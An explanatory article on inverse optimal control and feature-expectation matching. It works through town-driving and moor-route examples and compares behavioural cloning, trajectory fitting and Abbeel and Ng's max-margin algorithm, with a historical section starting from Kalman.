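# Feature matching in inverse optimal control: when a learned cost function reproduces demonstrated behaviour on average

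## What is inverse optimal control?

Inverse optimal control is the problem of learning a cost function from behaviour. A person performs a task, a computer records it, and a learning algorithm searches for a cost function under which the recorded behaviour would have been a good choice. A planner (an algorithm that finds low-cost behaviour) can then use that function in places where nobody has given a demonstration. Researchers have used the method to predict drivers' routes, to steer robots over rough ground and to place the feet of walking machines. Bagnell (2015) notes in *An Invitation to Imitation* that people can demonstrate all these tasks but find them difficult to program by hand.

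Driving is the usual example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of what a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, which is slow. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes off-road robots in which the code that turned terrain measurements into costs needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other part of the system.

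### A drive across town

A driver lives on Mill Lane and wants to reach the railway station across town. Every route starts along Mill Lane and finishes on Station Road. In between, the driver can take High Street, which is quick but has two turns across oncoming traffic, or River Road, which is a little slower and has one, or the ring road, which is slow and has none.

The **state** describes the situation at one moment, here the road segment the car is on. An **action** is a choice open to the driver in that state, here the turn at the end of the segment. Control engineers call an action a "control input", and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) uses the two terms interchangeably. A **trajectory** is the sequence of states and actions in one run: Mill Lane, turn into River Road, River Road, turn into Station Road, Station Road, park.

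A **policy** is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A driver who always takes River Road has a deterministic policy, and one who tosses a coin to choose a turn at the end of Mill Lane has a stochastic one. The **dynamics** give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a road map the dynamics are nearly deterministic, because a driver who turns into a road usually ends up on it.

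Policy and dynamics together determine how likely each trajectory is. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here s₀ is the starting state, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and π is the policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression. If the driver chooses River Road half the time, and flooding diverts one car in ten at the turning, the River Road trajectory has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the driver controls only the first factor.

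The driver also cannot control the **context**, which is the setting of one planning problem. It includes where the trip starts and ends, which roads are shut, and how heavy the traffic is that morning. Osa and colleagues use the word for the conditions relevant to a task, which typically stay fixed while the task runs. For a robot hitting a ball, the ball's position can be part of the context. Context has its own name because a change in it can change the best route without changing the driver's preferences.

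Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked on this same problem at full scale. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, then matched 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers to that map. Each trip had its own destination and so posed a slightly different planning problem. They assumed that the drivers' preferences did not depend on the destination, which let them learn a single cost function from all the training trips. This assumption could be wrong (a driver taking a passenger to the airport may care more about saving time), but without something like it each trip would need its own cost function.

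### From cost to behaviour

A **feature**, written φ, is a measured quantity from which the cost is built. For the town, two will do: φ₁ is the number of minutes a step takes, and φ₂ is 1 if the step ends in a turn across oncoming traffic and 0 otherwise. The cost of a step is a weighted sum of its features:

cost = λ · φ = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂

The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its steps. The cost is linear in the features, but the features can be anything measurable, including the square of a speed or the output of an image classifier. Real applications use many more than two features. *An Invitation to Imitation* mentions expected travel time, road gradient, tolls, the number of lanes and whether a church stands on the segment. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and kinds of turn.

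If we set λ₁ to 1, cost is measured in minutes, and λ₂ is the number of extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid one turn across traffic. High Street takes 12 minutes and has two such turns, River Road takes 14 and has one, and the ring road takes 19 and has none, so their total costs are 12 + 2λ₂, 14 + λ₂ and 19.

| Weight on a crossing turn (λ₂) | High Street | River Road | Ring road | Cheapest route |
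|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 19 | High Street |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 19 | River Road |
| 6 | 24 | 20 | 19 | Ring road |

Filling in that table means solving the **forward problem** of finding the behaviour with the lowest expected cost, given a cost function, the dynamics and a context. This is what a planner does, and it is the standard problem in optimal control. The calculation is the same wherever the weights came from, but it depends on the choice of features. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that some drivers want the shortest route while others will go further for pleasant scenery. No setting of λ₁ and λ₂ can represent a preference for the view from River Road.

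Much of the literature uses rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so maximising one is the same as minimising the other. Abbeel and Ng's w and Ziebart and colleagues' θ are the feature weights in a reward, so they correspond to −λ here.

### From behaviour back to cost

In the **inverse problem**, an observer knows the map, the context and the features, sees what the driver did, and tries to infer the weights. The driver is called the **demonstrator**, whether or not the driving was optimal.

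Machine learning researchers mostly call inverse optimal control "inverse reinforcement learning". In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell prefers the older name because researchers usually pose the inverse problem with known dynamics and an unknown reward, whereas reinforcement learning studies agents that know neither and have to learn by trial. The older name also keeps the link to a control literature that goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) treat the two fields as effectively equivalent for the inverse problem and use the terms interchangeably. Bagnell's argument seems right for methods that call a planner with a known map, but weaker for those that Osa and colleagues class separately as "model-free" because they don't use a model of the dynamics.

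Suppose the observer sees the driver take River Road and assumes the choice was optimal. River Road beats High Street when λ₂ is above 2, and it beats the ring road when λ₂ is below 5, so the observer can conclude only that λ₂ is between 2 and 5. Multiplying both weights by ten also does not change which route has the lowest cost.

Setting both weights to zero is a worse answer. Every route then has zero cost, so River Road is optimal, but so is any other behaviour, including circling the town indefinitely. (A constant cost per road segment would also make the three routes tie, since each has three segments, but it would at least rule out the circling.) In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named this problem "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue, because a great many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues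 still list the all-zero reward among the solutions in 2026. Requiring only that the demonstrator be optimal under the learned cost is therefore too weak, and every practical method adds some further condition.

One way around the difficulty is to skip the cost function and learn the mapping from states to actions directly. This is called **behavioural cloning**, and it is an ordinary prediction task with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct answers. Its best-known early success was ALVINN, a driving system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. While a person drove, a computer stored coarse camera images and the matching steering angles. A small neural network, with a 30-by-32 grid of inputs and five hidden units, learned to produce the steering angle from the image.

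In the town example, cloning means counting how often the driver turns into each road at the end of Mill Lane and using those frequencies as the policy. Cao and colleagues note that the frequencies converge on the demonstrator's true policy if the observation goes on long enough and visits every state, so the zero-cost problem does not arise. But cloning involves no planner and no λ, and the counts from Mill Lane do not provide an estimate of how many minutes a crossing turn is worth to the driver.

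### Feature expectations

Inverse optimal control keeps the cost and the planner, so it needs some other test of whether the learned behaviour resembles the demonstrations. The best-known test compares averages of the features. The **feature expectation** of a policy π is the average total of each feature over the trajectories that the policy produces:

μ(π) = E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

E is the average over trajectories, weighted by the probabilities p(τ) above, and the result has one entry per feature. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Abbeel and Ng defined μ for tasks that go on indefinitely, so they needed γ below 1 to keep the sum finite. A trip across town ends, so γ can be 1, which makes the discounted sum a plain sum.

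Nobody can observe μ for the demonstrator directly, because the demonstrator's policy is unknown. Abbeel and Ng estimate it by adding up the features along each recorded trajectory and averaging the totals over the m recordings:

μ̂ = (1/m) ∑ᵢ ∑ₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Say the driver takes a different route on each of three mornings. Each pair below gives minutes, then turns across traffic.

| Trip | Mill Lane | Middle road | Station Road | Total |
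|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, by High Street | (3, 1) | (7, 1) | (2, 0) | (12, 2) |
| Tuesday, by River Road | (3, 0) | (9, 1) | (2, 0) | (14, 1) |
| Wednesday, by the ring road | (3, 0) | (14, 0) | (2, 0) | (19, 0) |

The three trips total 45 minutes and 3 turns, so with m = 3 the estimate is μ̂ = (15, 1). None of the trips took 15 minutes. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the first entry would fall to 13.62, because discounting gives less weight to the minutes on the middle road and on Station Road.

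Three trips are a small sample, so their average may differ from the driver's true feature expectation. A driver who takes River Road eight days in ten and each of the other roads one day in ten has a true feature expectation of (14.3, 1), but could still produce these three mornings by chance. With more recordings, the estimate converges to the true value.

The same formula applies to the learner, whose policy comes from a planner running on the learned cost. **Feature matching** (or moment matching) is the condition that the learner and the demonstrator have equal feature expectations, μ(π_learner) = μ(π_demonstrator).

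## Why match the features of a cost rather than the demonstrated trajectories?

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the expected cost depends only on the weights and the features' averages. Two policies with the same averages therefore have the same expected cost, even if nobody knows the weights. This means a policy can imitate a driver by matching the driver's feature averages, and do equally well without taking the same roads.

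### The equal-cost guarantee

Let λ be the demonstrator's true weights, which the learner does not know, and let C(π) be the expected cost of a policy π under those weights. Then:

C(π) = E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ λ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

C(π) = λ · E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

C(π) = λ · μ(π)

The top line is the definition of expected cost. The weights are the same at every step of every trajectory, so they can move outside the sum and the average, and what remains inside is the feature expectation μ(π). Subtracting the demonstrator's cost from the learner's gives:

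C(π_learner) − C(π_demonstrator) = λ · (μ(π_learner) − μ(π_demonstrator))

If the two feature expectations are equal, the bracket is zero, so the difference in cost is zero for every λ. The proof does not require the learner to have found the right weights or the demonstrator to be optimal.

In practice the match is only approximate. Suppose the vector in the bracket has length ε. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so if λ has length at most 1:

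|C(π_learner) − C(π_demonstrator)| ≤ ‖λ‖ · ‖μ(π_learner) − μ(π_demonstrator)‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

Abbeel and Ng gave this argument for rewards. Suppose the learner exceeds the demonstrator by 0.3 on one feature and 0.4 on the other, so that ε, the length of the difference, is 0.5. With weights λ = (0.6, 0.8), the cost gap is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, the largest possible when λ has length at most 1. With weights (1, 0), the gap is 0.3. The limit on the length of λ only sets the unit of cost. Weights of (1, 1) have length 1.41, so the bound becomes 1.41ε.

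The key assumption is that the true cost is linear in the chosen features. If the true cost has another part that can raise or lower a trajectory's total by up to η, the gap between the learner and the demonstrator can grow by 2η, because the learner's cost may be η higher than the features suggest and the demonstrator's η lower. Abbeel and Ng state a similar result for their method, in which the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any one state. So slightly wrong features have a limited effect, but omitting an important one can make the guarantee worthless.

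### Three routes with no road in common

Suppose three roads cross a moor to a ferry, and the cost's two features are travel time in minutes and kilometres of rough road. The demonstrator splits trips evenly between Moor Road and Valley Road. The learner always takes Quarry Lane, which doesn't overlap with either.

| Route | Minutes | Rough km | Cost at weights (1, 1) | Cost at weights (1, 2) | Cost at weights (2, 1) |
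|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moor Road | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Valley Road | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Demonstrator's average | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| Quarry Lane (learner) | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 22 |

The last two rows agree at every weighting, since both equal 10λ₁ + 2λ₂. At weights (1, 1), all three routes cost 12, so neither the demonstrator nor the learner could do better. At (1, 2), Valley Road alone is optimal, and the demonstrator and the learner both incur a cost 2 higher than they would on that route. Feature matching guarantees only that the learner does as well as the demonstrator, who may not do very well.

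Now suppose the ferry leaves in 11 minutes. The demonstrator misses it on every Valley Road day, which is half the time, while the learner always catches it. If missing the ferry adds the equivalent of 10 minutes to the cost of a trip, the demonstrator's average cost is 5 minutes higher than the learner's. Minutes and rough kilometres cannot capture this penalty, because it depends on whether a trip takes more than 11 minutes, and an average of 10 does not show how often that happens. A third feature, equal to 1 for a late arrival and 0 otherwise, would average 0.5 for the demonstrator and 0 for the learner.

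### Following the recorded path

The alternative is to treat the recorded trajectory as the target. Abbeel and Ng describe a 1997 method of Atkeson and Schaal in which a robot arm follows a demonstrated movement, with a penalty that grows as the square of the deviation from it. This suits tasks where the movement is the goal and the surroundings don't change. Abbeel and Ng object that it would not work on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. If the demonstrator moved left after 300 metres to pass a lorry, a car that repeats the manoeuvre the next day may move into another lorry. A cost on closeness to other vehicles still applies in the new traffic, so a planner can use it to find a new path.

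Trajectory distance is more sensibly used to choose the weights of a cost. Mombaur and colleagues did this in 2010 for the paths people take when walking to a goal. An outer search varies the weights. For each set, a planner computes the best trajectory in the same context as the recording, and the score is the summed squared difference between the planned and recorded trajectories. The result is still a cost function, so a planner can use it in new contexts. Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues also rewarded similarity to the demonstrated behaviour in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control* (2015). They wanted a method for systems such as humanoid robots, where demonstrations are often noisy or incomplete.

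Fitting weights this way avoids the lorry problem, but it works poorly when the demonstrator's route varies. On the moor, no single trajectory is close to both Moor Road and Valley Road, and squared distance in position would favour a path midway between them, even if there is no road there. It would also penalise Quarry Lane for its position, although its cost to the demonstrator would be exactly the same.

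Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl compared the approaches directly in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2013). They simulated three systems: a linear system with a quadratic cost, a unicycle that steers on a plane, and a thin elastic rod held at both ends, whose shape minimises its elastic energy. In each of 50 trials per system, with random start or end conditions, they gave each method the correct features and one perfect recording of an optimal trajectory. They then compared the learned weights, the feature totals and the predicted trajectory with the true ones. The table gives the averages for Mombaur and colleagues' trajectory fitting and for Abbeel and Ng's feature-based method.

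| System | Fitted to | Seconds | Weight error | Feature error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Trajectory | 280 | 0.070 | 0.0023 | 0.000014 |
| Linear | Features | 68 | 0.17 | 0.0031 | 0.00010 |
| Unicycle | Trajectory | 448 | 0.033 | 0.0035 | 0.000016 |
| Unicycle | Features | 63 | 0.51 | 0.017 | 0.0011 |
| Elastic rod | Trajectory | 95 | 0.034 | 0.0000007 | 0.000019 |
| Elastic rod | Features | 9 | 0.89 | 0.0062 | 0.0080 |

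Trajectory fitting was more accurate on every measure, including the features, though it took between four and eleven times as long. However, the test conditions favoured it. The recordings had no noise, the demonstrator was optimal and the system was deterministic, so a planner that reproduced the trajectory automatically reproduced its features. Matching the features does not guarantee reproducing the trajectory, as the elastic rod shows, where a feature error of 0.006 went with a weight error of 0.89, when the true weights have length at most 1. The comparison also scored each prediction against the recording that the method had learned from, so it does not show which learned cost would do better in a new context.

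Johnson and colleagues' own method beat both. It looks for the weights under which the recording comes closest to satisfying the equations that any optimal trajectory must satisfy, so it never calls a planner. It took 1 to 4 seconds, with weight errors below 0.0001. Johnson and colleagues then added terms to the true cost that the known features could not express. All the methods still learned costs that approximated the recording. The planner-based methods performed well when the added terms were small and worse when they were larger. With the larger terms, the new method performed about as well as the planner-based ones.

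### From a few features to all of them

Matching more features constrains the learner more. If the only features are minutes and rough kilometres, taking Quarry Lane matches the demonstrations. Adding late arrivals as a feature rules out Quarry Lane, and adding a feature for "took Moor Road" would force the learner to take Moor Road half the time.

A draft textbook chapter, *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, describes this range. It measures the mismatch between two distributions over trajectories, p and q, by the worst gap in any function f from a chosen set F:

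D(p, q) = max over f in F of ( E_p[f] − E_q[f] )

If F contains only a few features, many different distributions have D = 0. If F contains all products of powers of the variables (the "moments" of statistics), matching them implies convergence in distribution. If F contains all bounded functions, D = 0 means that the distributions are identical, because the function that is 1 inside any given set of trajectories and 0 outside it is bounded, so both distributions must give every set the same probability. Between these extremes, F can be the set of functions that change no faster than their input, which makes D the "earth mover" distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

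A larger F protects against more possible costs, including the ferry deadline, but it needs more data. The error in one feature's average shrinks as 1/√N with N recordings, but a large F requires a search for the function that best separates the learner from the recordings, and some functions will separate them by chance. If F contained every bounded function, a learner that matched three recorded mornings would replay each of them a third of the time. It would then be following recorded paths again, which feature matching was meant to avoid.

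*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) compares feature matching with step-by-step imitation on the same data, using language models and a rich set of features. It is not inverse optimal control, since it involves no planner and learns no explicit cost. Language models are usually fine-tuned to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) of a reference answer, which is behavioural cloning with text as the state. Jelassi and colleagues instead let the model write eight-token continuations and passed these through a frozen copy of the original model. They then adjusted the trainable model so that the average internal activations its continuations produced in the frozen copy moved towards those produced by the reference text.

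They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 programming questions with answers. When it always picked its most likely token, the feature-matched model solved 54.8% of the test problems and the next-token model 48.3%. Feature matching also gave better next-token predictions on held-out data (a loss of 0.207 against 0.289), although next-token training directly optimises that loss. On raw code without questions, the two losses were almost equal, at 0.499 and 0.501, but the feature-matched model was still more accurate. These are each method's best results over several settings. Replacing the frozen model's weights with random ones made the results only modestly worse, which suggests that the exact choice of features matters less when there are thousands of them than when there are two. The match was also stricter than the one on the moor, because it compared averages separately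 for each prompt.

### Do cloning errors compound?

Behavioural cloning trains a learner to copy the demonstrator's actions. If the learner copies the action in every state, it will produce the same trajectories, and all the features will match without anybody choosing them.

The standard objection to copying demonstrated trajectories is that small errors compound. A driver model trained to copy recordings learns only from states that the demonstrator visited. If it drifts towards the verge, it reaches positions missing from the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose a task has a horizon of H steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, and the model errs with probability ε at each step in familiar states. In the worst case, one error ruins the rest of the run. An error at step t then adds a cost of up to H − t, and summing over all steps gives an expected added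 cost of about εH²/2. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 5. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, it would be 0.1.

Ross and Bagnell published this argument in 2010, with a three-state example in which the quadratic growth occurs. One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act and asks the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches. Its error grows only linearly with H if the demonstrator can recover from a wrong action at little added cost.

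Feature matching works without querying the demonstrator, but it requires a way to find out where the learner's own policy leads, either from a known map or by trial. It averages features over the learner's own trajectories, so any time the learner spends on the verge affects the averages. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the reward's features are matched in this way, the worst-case loss grows at most linearly with the horizon.

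*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defends cloning by showing that the quadratic growth comes partly from how earlier work measured training error. The older analysis averages the number of wrong actions over the steps. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, this average falls as log|Π|/n, regardless of trajectory length. The chance of at least one error in a run can be H times larger, and each error can raise the total cost by up to R, the range of total cost, so the bound is proportional to RH · log|Π|/n.

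Foster and colleagues instead analyse the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the demonstrator's actions. Minimising it finds the policy that makes the whole recorded trajectories most probable. This directly bounds the difference between the learned policy's distribution over trajectories and the demonstrator's, at a rate of log|Π|/n with no factor of H.

It remains to turn that difference into cost. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given state, consider the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because until they first disagree they produce the same trajectories. So the learner can measure it on the demonstrator's states and apply it to its own. A disagreement costs at most R, and with probability at least 1 − δ the final bound is:

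C(π_clone) − C(π_demonstrator) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

If each step costs at most 1, then R is at most H and the bound grows linearly with H. If the total cost has a fixed limit regardless of length, as when a task either succeeds or fails, the bound does not depend on the horizon. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, even one that can question the demonstrator, can improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments they cloned policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss, scaled to remove the effect of length, did not grow with the horizon.

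The result is consistent with the verge example, where one error can still ruin a run, but it shows that log loss makes such errors rarer than the older analysis assumed. It requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's, a property called **realizability**, and that the policy reuse the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own parameters, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic growth returns. The quadratic growth also returns if the demonstrator acts at random and every step can add to the cost, although in that case questioning the demonstrator does not remove it in general.

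### When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator

Realizability is the condition most likely to fail. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a self-driving car that cannot recognise hand gestures at a junction, and so cannot learn to copy a driver who responds to them, however much data it has. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the remaining question in such cases as how close the learner can come to the performance of the best policy available to it.

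Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 counts against plain cloning here. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases in which some available policy's trajectory distribution is within squared distance ε² of the demonstrator's, yet log-loss cloning picks a policy at a squared distance of order ε²H, which again grows with the horizon H. They prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step can suffer a factor of order H, even if it can query the demonstrator. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle but requires a computationally impractical search.

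But distance between distributions may be too strict a test. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a far smaller model trained to imitate it. On competition mathematics problems, the lengths of their answers alone put the two distributions at least 30 percentage points apart, while their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. As in the Quarry Lane case, the behaviour differs greatly but the cost is nearly the same.

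Zhang and colleagues also give an example of when an imperfect copy is good enough. The demonstrator picks points on a plane, scattered around (−2, 2), and a point succeeds if its vertical coordinate is not negative. A learner that can adjust only the vertical centre of its scatter, with the horizontal centre fixed at 0, settles at (0, 2) and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A learner whose two centre coordinates must be equal settles at (0, 0) and succeeds half the time. Both learners get the horizontal centre wrong, which doesn't affect success, but the second also gets the vertical centre wrong, which does. Features are a way to specify in advance which errors affect the outcome.

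Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for a learner that has only recordings. If nearly all of the demonstrator's answers are good ones that the learner cannot produce, and only one in C is a good one that it can, the learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to C. This limit applies even to single-step tasks, so it does not depend on compounding errors. When the learner could represent the demonstrator, however, their experiments supported Foster and colleagues. Ordinary cloning matched the demonstrator's accuracy on three arithmetic and mathematics tasks, and interaction brought no improvement.

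Cloning can also fail for reasons other than a limited learner:

- **Noisy demonstrators.** Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random and a learner that should do as well as the noise-free version. From recordings alone, the data required can grow exponentially with the horizon. If one action in ten is noise, a clean run of 100 steps turns up about once in 38,000 demonstrations. With questions to the noisy demonstrator along the learner's own path, the growth is only polynomial.
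- **Continuous actions.** *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that simple cloning methods can suffer errors exponential in the horizon, even when the training problem is easy and the recordings are arbitrarily long. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the intuition: a good fit to the recordings certifies a match only near the recorded trajectories. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth.
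- **Rounded actions.** Some systems convert continuous actions into a fixed set of values before cloning. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a lower bound in which the rounding error adds to the error from limited data, and the sum grows linearly with the horizon.

Matching the cost may help a limited learner more than matching the actions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes, and must interact with the environment to find out which are most serious. They prove that a form of inverse reinforcement learning can then avoid quadratic growth in error, if the learner's policies meet a condition on how well they can improve on one another in the states the demonstrator visits.

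In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) present OVI, an algorithm that aims to achieve the demonstrator's expected reward without copying the distribution of actions, and that queries the demonstrator in states the learner reaches. OVI needs a model that can represent how good each action is for the demonstrator, and this model can be much simpler than one that represents the demonstrator's policy. In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a reward-based method that used only recordings, by the widest margins when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

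Viano and colleagues also prove that, without stronger assumptions, any method limited to recorded demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. That result does not apply to inverse optimal control with a known map, because the planner can compute where the learner's own choices lead without asking the demonstrator.

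## How did feature expectation matching arise?

Researchers had been working on the inverse problem for about forty years before Abbeel and Ng proposed feature matching in 2004. They had mostly tried to find the cost function itself. Over time their methods covered more realistic behaviour, but the problem remained that many cost functions explain the same behaviour.

### Kalman's question

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy, worked back to the criteria that lead to it, and solved some simple cases. In a 1964 paper, Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost.

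Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, describe engineers who were already adjusting costs by hand until the controller seemed good. Since the engineers' judgment was the real criterion, the paper suggests starting from the controller and asking in what sense it is optimal.

Obermayer and Muckler point out that every controller, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost function, so asking whether a controller is optimal is trivial without restrictions. Kalman therefore considered only linear systems with constant coefficients, one control variable and a quadratic cost. He also assumed that the controller could measure every state variable and steer the system to any state. Under these conditions, he proved that an optimal controller must be stable, and that a controller is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect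 of variations in the system's components.

Suppose a quantity x drifts away from zero at a rate equal to its own size, and a control u pushes it back, so that dx/dt = x + u. The controller is u = −gx, where g is the gain, and the cost is the integral of qx² + ru², with q at least zero and r positive. Standard control theory says that a stabilising gain is optimal when:

q = r(g² − 2g)

A gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3r. Any gain above 1 brings x back to zero, but a gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75r, which rewards distance from the target. A controller with that gain is therefore stable but not optimal for any allowed cost. It also fails Kalman's feedback condition. A 1% change in the controller's gain changes the steady response of the whole loop by about 2% when the gain is 1.5, compared with about 0.5% when it is 3.

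Obermayer and Muckler applied the theory to people by taking published mathematical models of human operators in control tasks and computing the weights for which each model would be optimal. The results were inconclusive. Some models did not fit the theory, but certain trends were consistent with operators optimising something.

Kalman's solution covered systems with a single input and a single output. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, Boyd and colleagues (1994) provided a simple convex formulation for systems with several of each. The equation above is quadratic in the gain, which is awkward when the gain is unknown. In the inverse problem, however, the gain is known, and the unknown weights q and r appear only linearly. The same holds when the gain and the weights are matrices, so finding the weights is a convex problem, in which a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local solution.

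These methods need a formula for the controller, but a driver can supply only some recorded trips. Road networks and traffic are also not linear systems with quadratic costs.

### Ng and Russell's many solutions

Stuart Russell took up the problem for machine learning in 1998, and Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given behaviour optimal. They used the **Markov decision process**, a model with states, actions, and random transitions that depend only on the current state and action.

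Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the definition of an optimal policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the driver collects the current state's reward whichever action comes next. The demonstrator's action is then optimal if it leads, on average, to states with the lowest expected future cost. Let c be the list of costs, one per state, and let P_D and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions and under some other action a. The expected future cost from each state is V = (I − γP_D)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, and the demonstrator is optimal when, for every action a:

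(P_a − P_D)(I − γP_D)⁻¹ c ≥ 0

Every line of this condition is a linear inequality in c. Setting c to zero satisfies them all, and the sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

For example, a driver on a two-lane road can stay in lane or change lane at each step, and always moves to the right lane and stays there. If each step costs c_L in the left lane and c_R in the right lane, this behaviour is optimal exactly when c_R ≤ c_L. Half of all pairs of costs satisfy this condition, including (0, 0) and (5, 5), which give the driver no reason to prefer the right lane.

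Ng and Russell chose among the solutions heuristically, by looking for the reward that most separates the demonstrator's action from the next best one, summed over states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also describes their penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours simple answers. A standard linear-programming solver can find the result. In the two-lane example, with costs limited to between −1 and 1, the solver maximises 2(c_L − c_R) − p(|c_L| + |c_R|), where p is the size of the penalty. If p is below 2, the solver returns c_L = 1 and c_R = −1, the most extreme pair allowed. If p is above 2, it returns zero for both costs. The driver's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the penalty.

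Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for the case where the observer has only sampled trajectories. It finds weights under which the demonstrator does better than the policies found so far, plans a new policy for those weights, and repeats. Abbeel and Ng used the same loop to find a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, rather than to recover the demonstrator's reward function.

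### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to recover the demonstrator's cost. They asked only for a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, which is enough for a nearly equal cost. The weights in their algorithm are a means of finding that policy. In terms of costs, the **max-margin** version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
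2. Find the weights λ, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Run the planner to find the optimal policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Writing μ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ_j for those of policy j, step 2 solves:

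t = max over ‖λ‖ ≤ 1 of min over j of λ · (μ_j − μ_D)

The demonstrator and each policy correspond to points in a space with one dimension per feature. Step 2 is to find the boundary that separates the demonstrator's point from all the policies' points by the widest gap, where λ is perpendicular to the boundary. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points, solves the same problem.

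In the example of the drive across town, High Street takes 12 minutes and has 2 crossing turns, written (12, 2). River Road is (14, 1), the ring road is (19, 0), and the demonstrator averages (15, 1). Suppose the planner can choose only among these three routes and the algorithm starts with High Street.

| Round | Policies so far | Weights (minutes, turns) | Margin t | Planner's new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
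| 1 | High Street | (−0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 | Ring road |
| 2 | High Street, ring road | (0.27, 0.96) | 0.14 | River Road |
| 3 | All three | None separate them | 0 | Stop |

The weights in round 1 favour long trips, which is implausible as a description of the driver. They are useful only because High Street is too quick, and they push the planner towards slower routes. In round 2, a crossing turn counts as 3.5 minutes. High Street and the ring road then total 19 minutes each, and River Road is lowest at 17.5.

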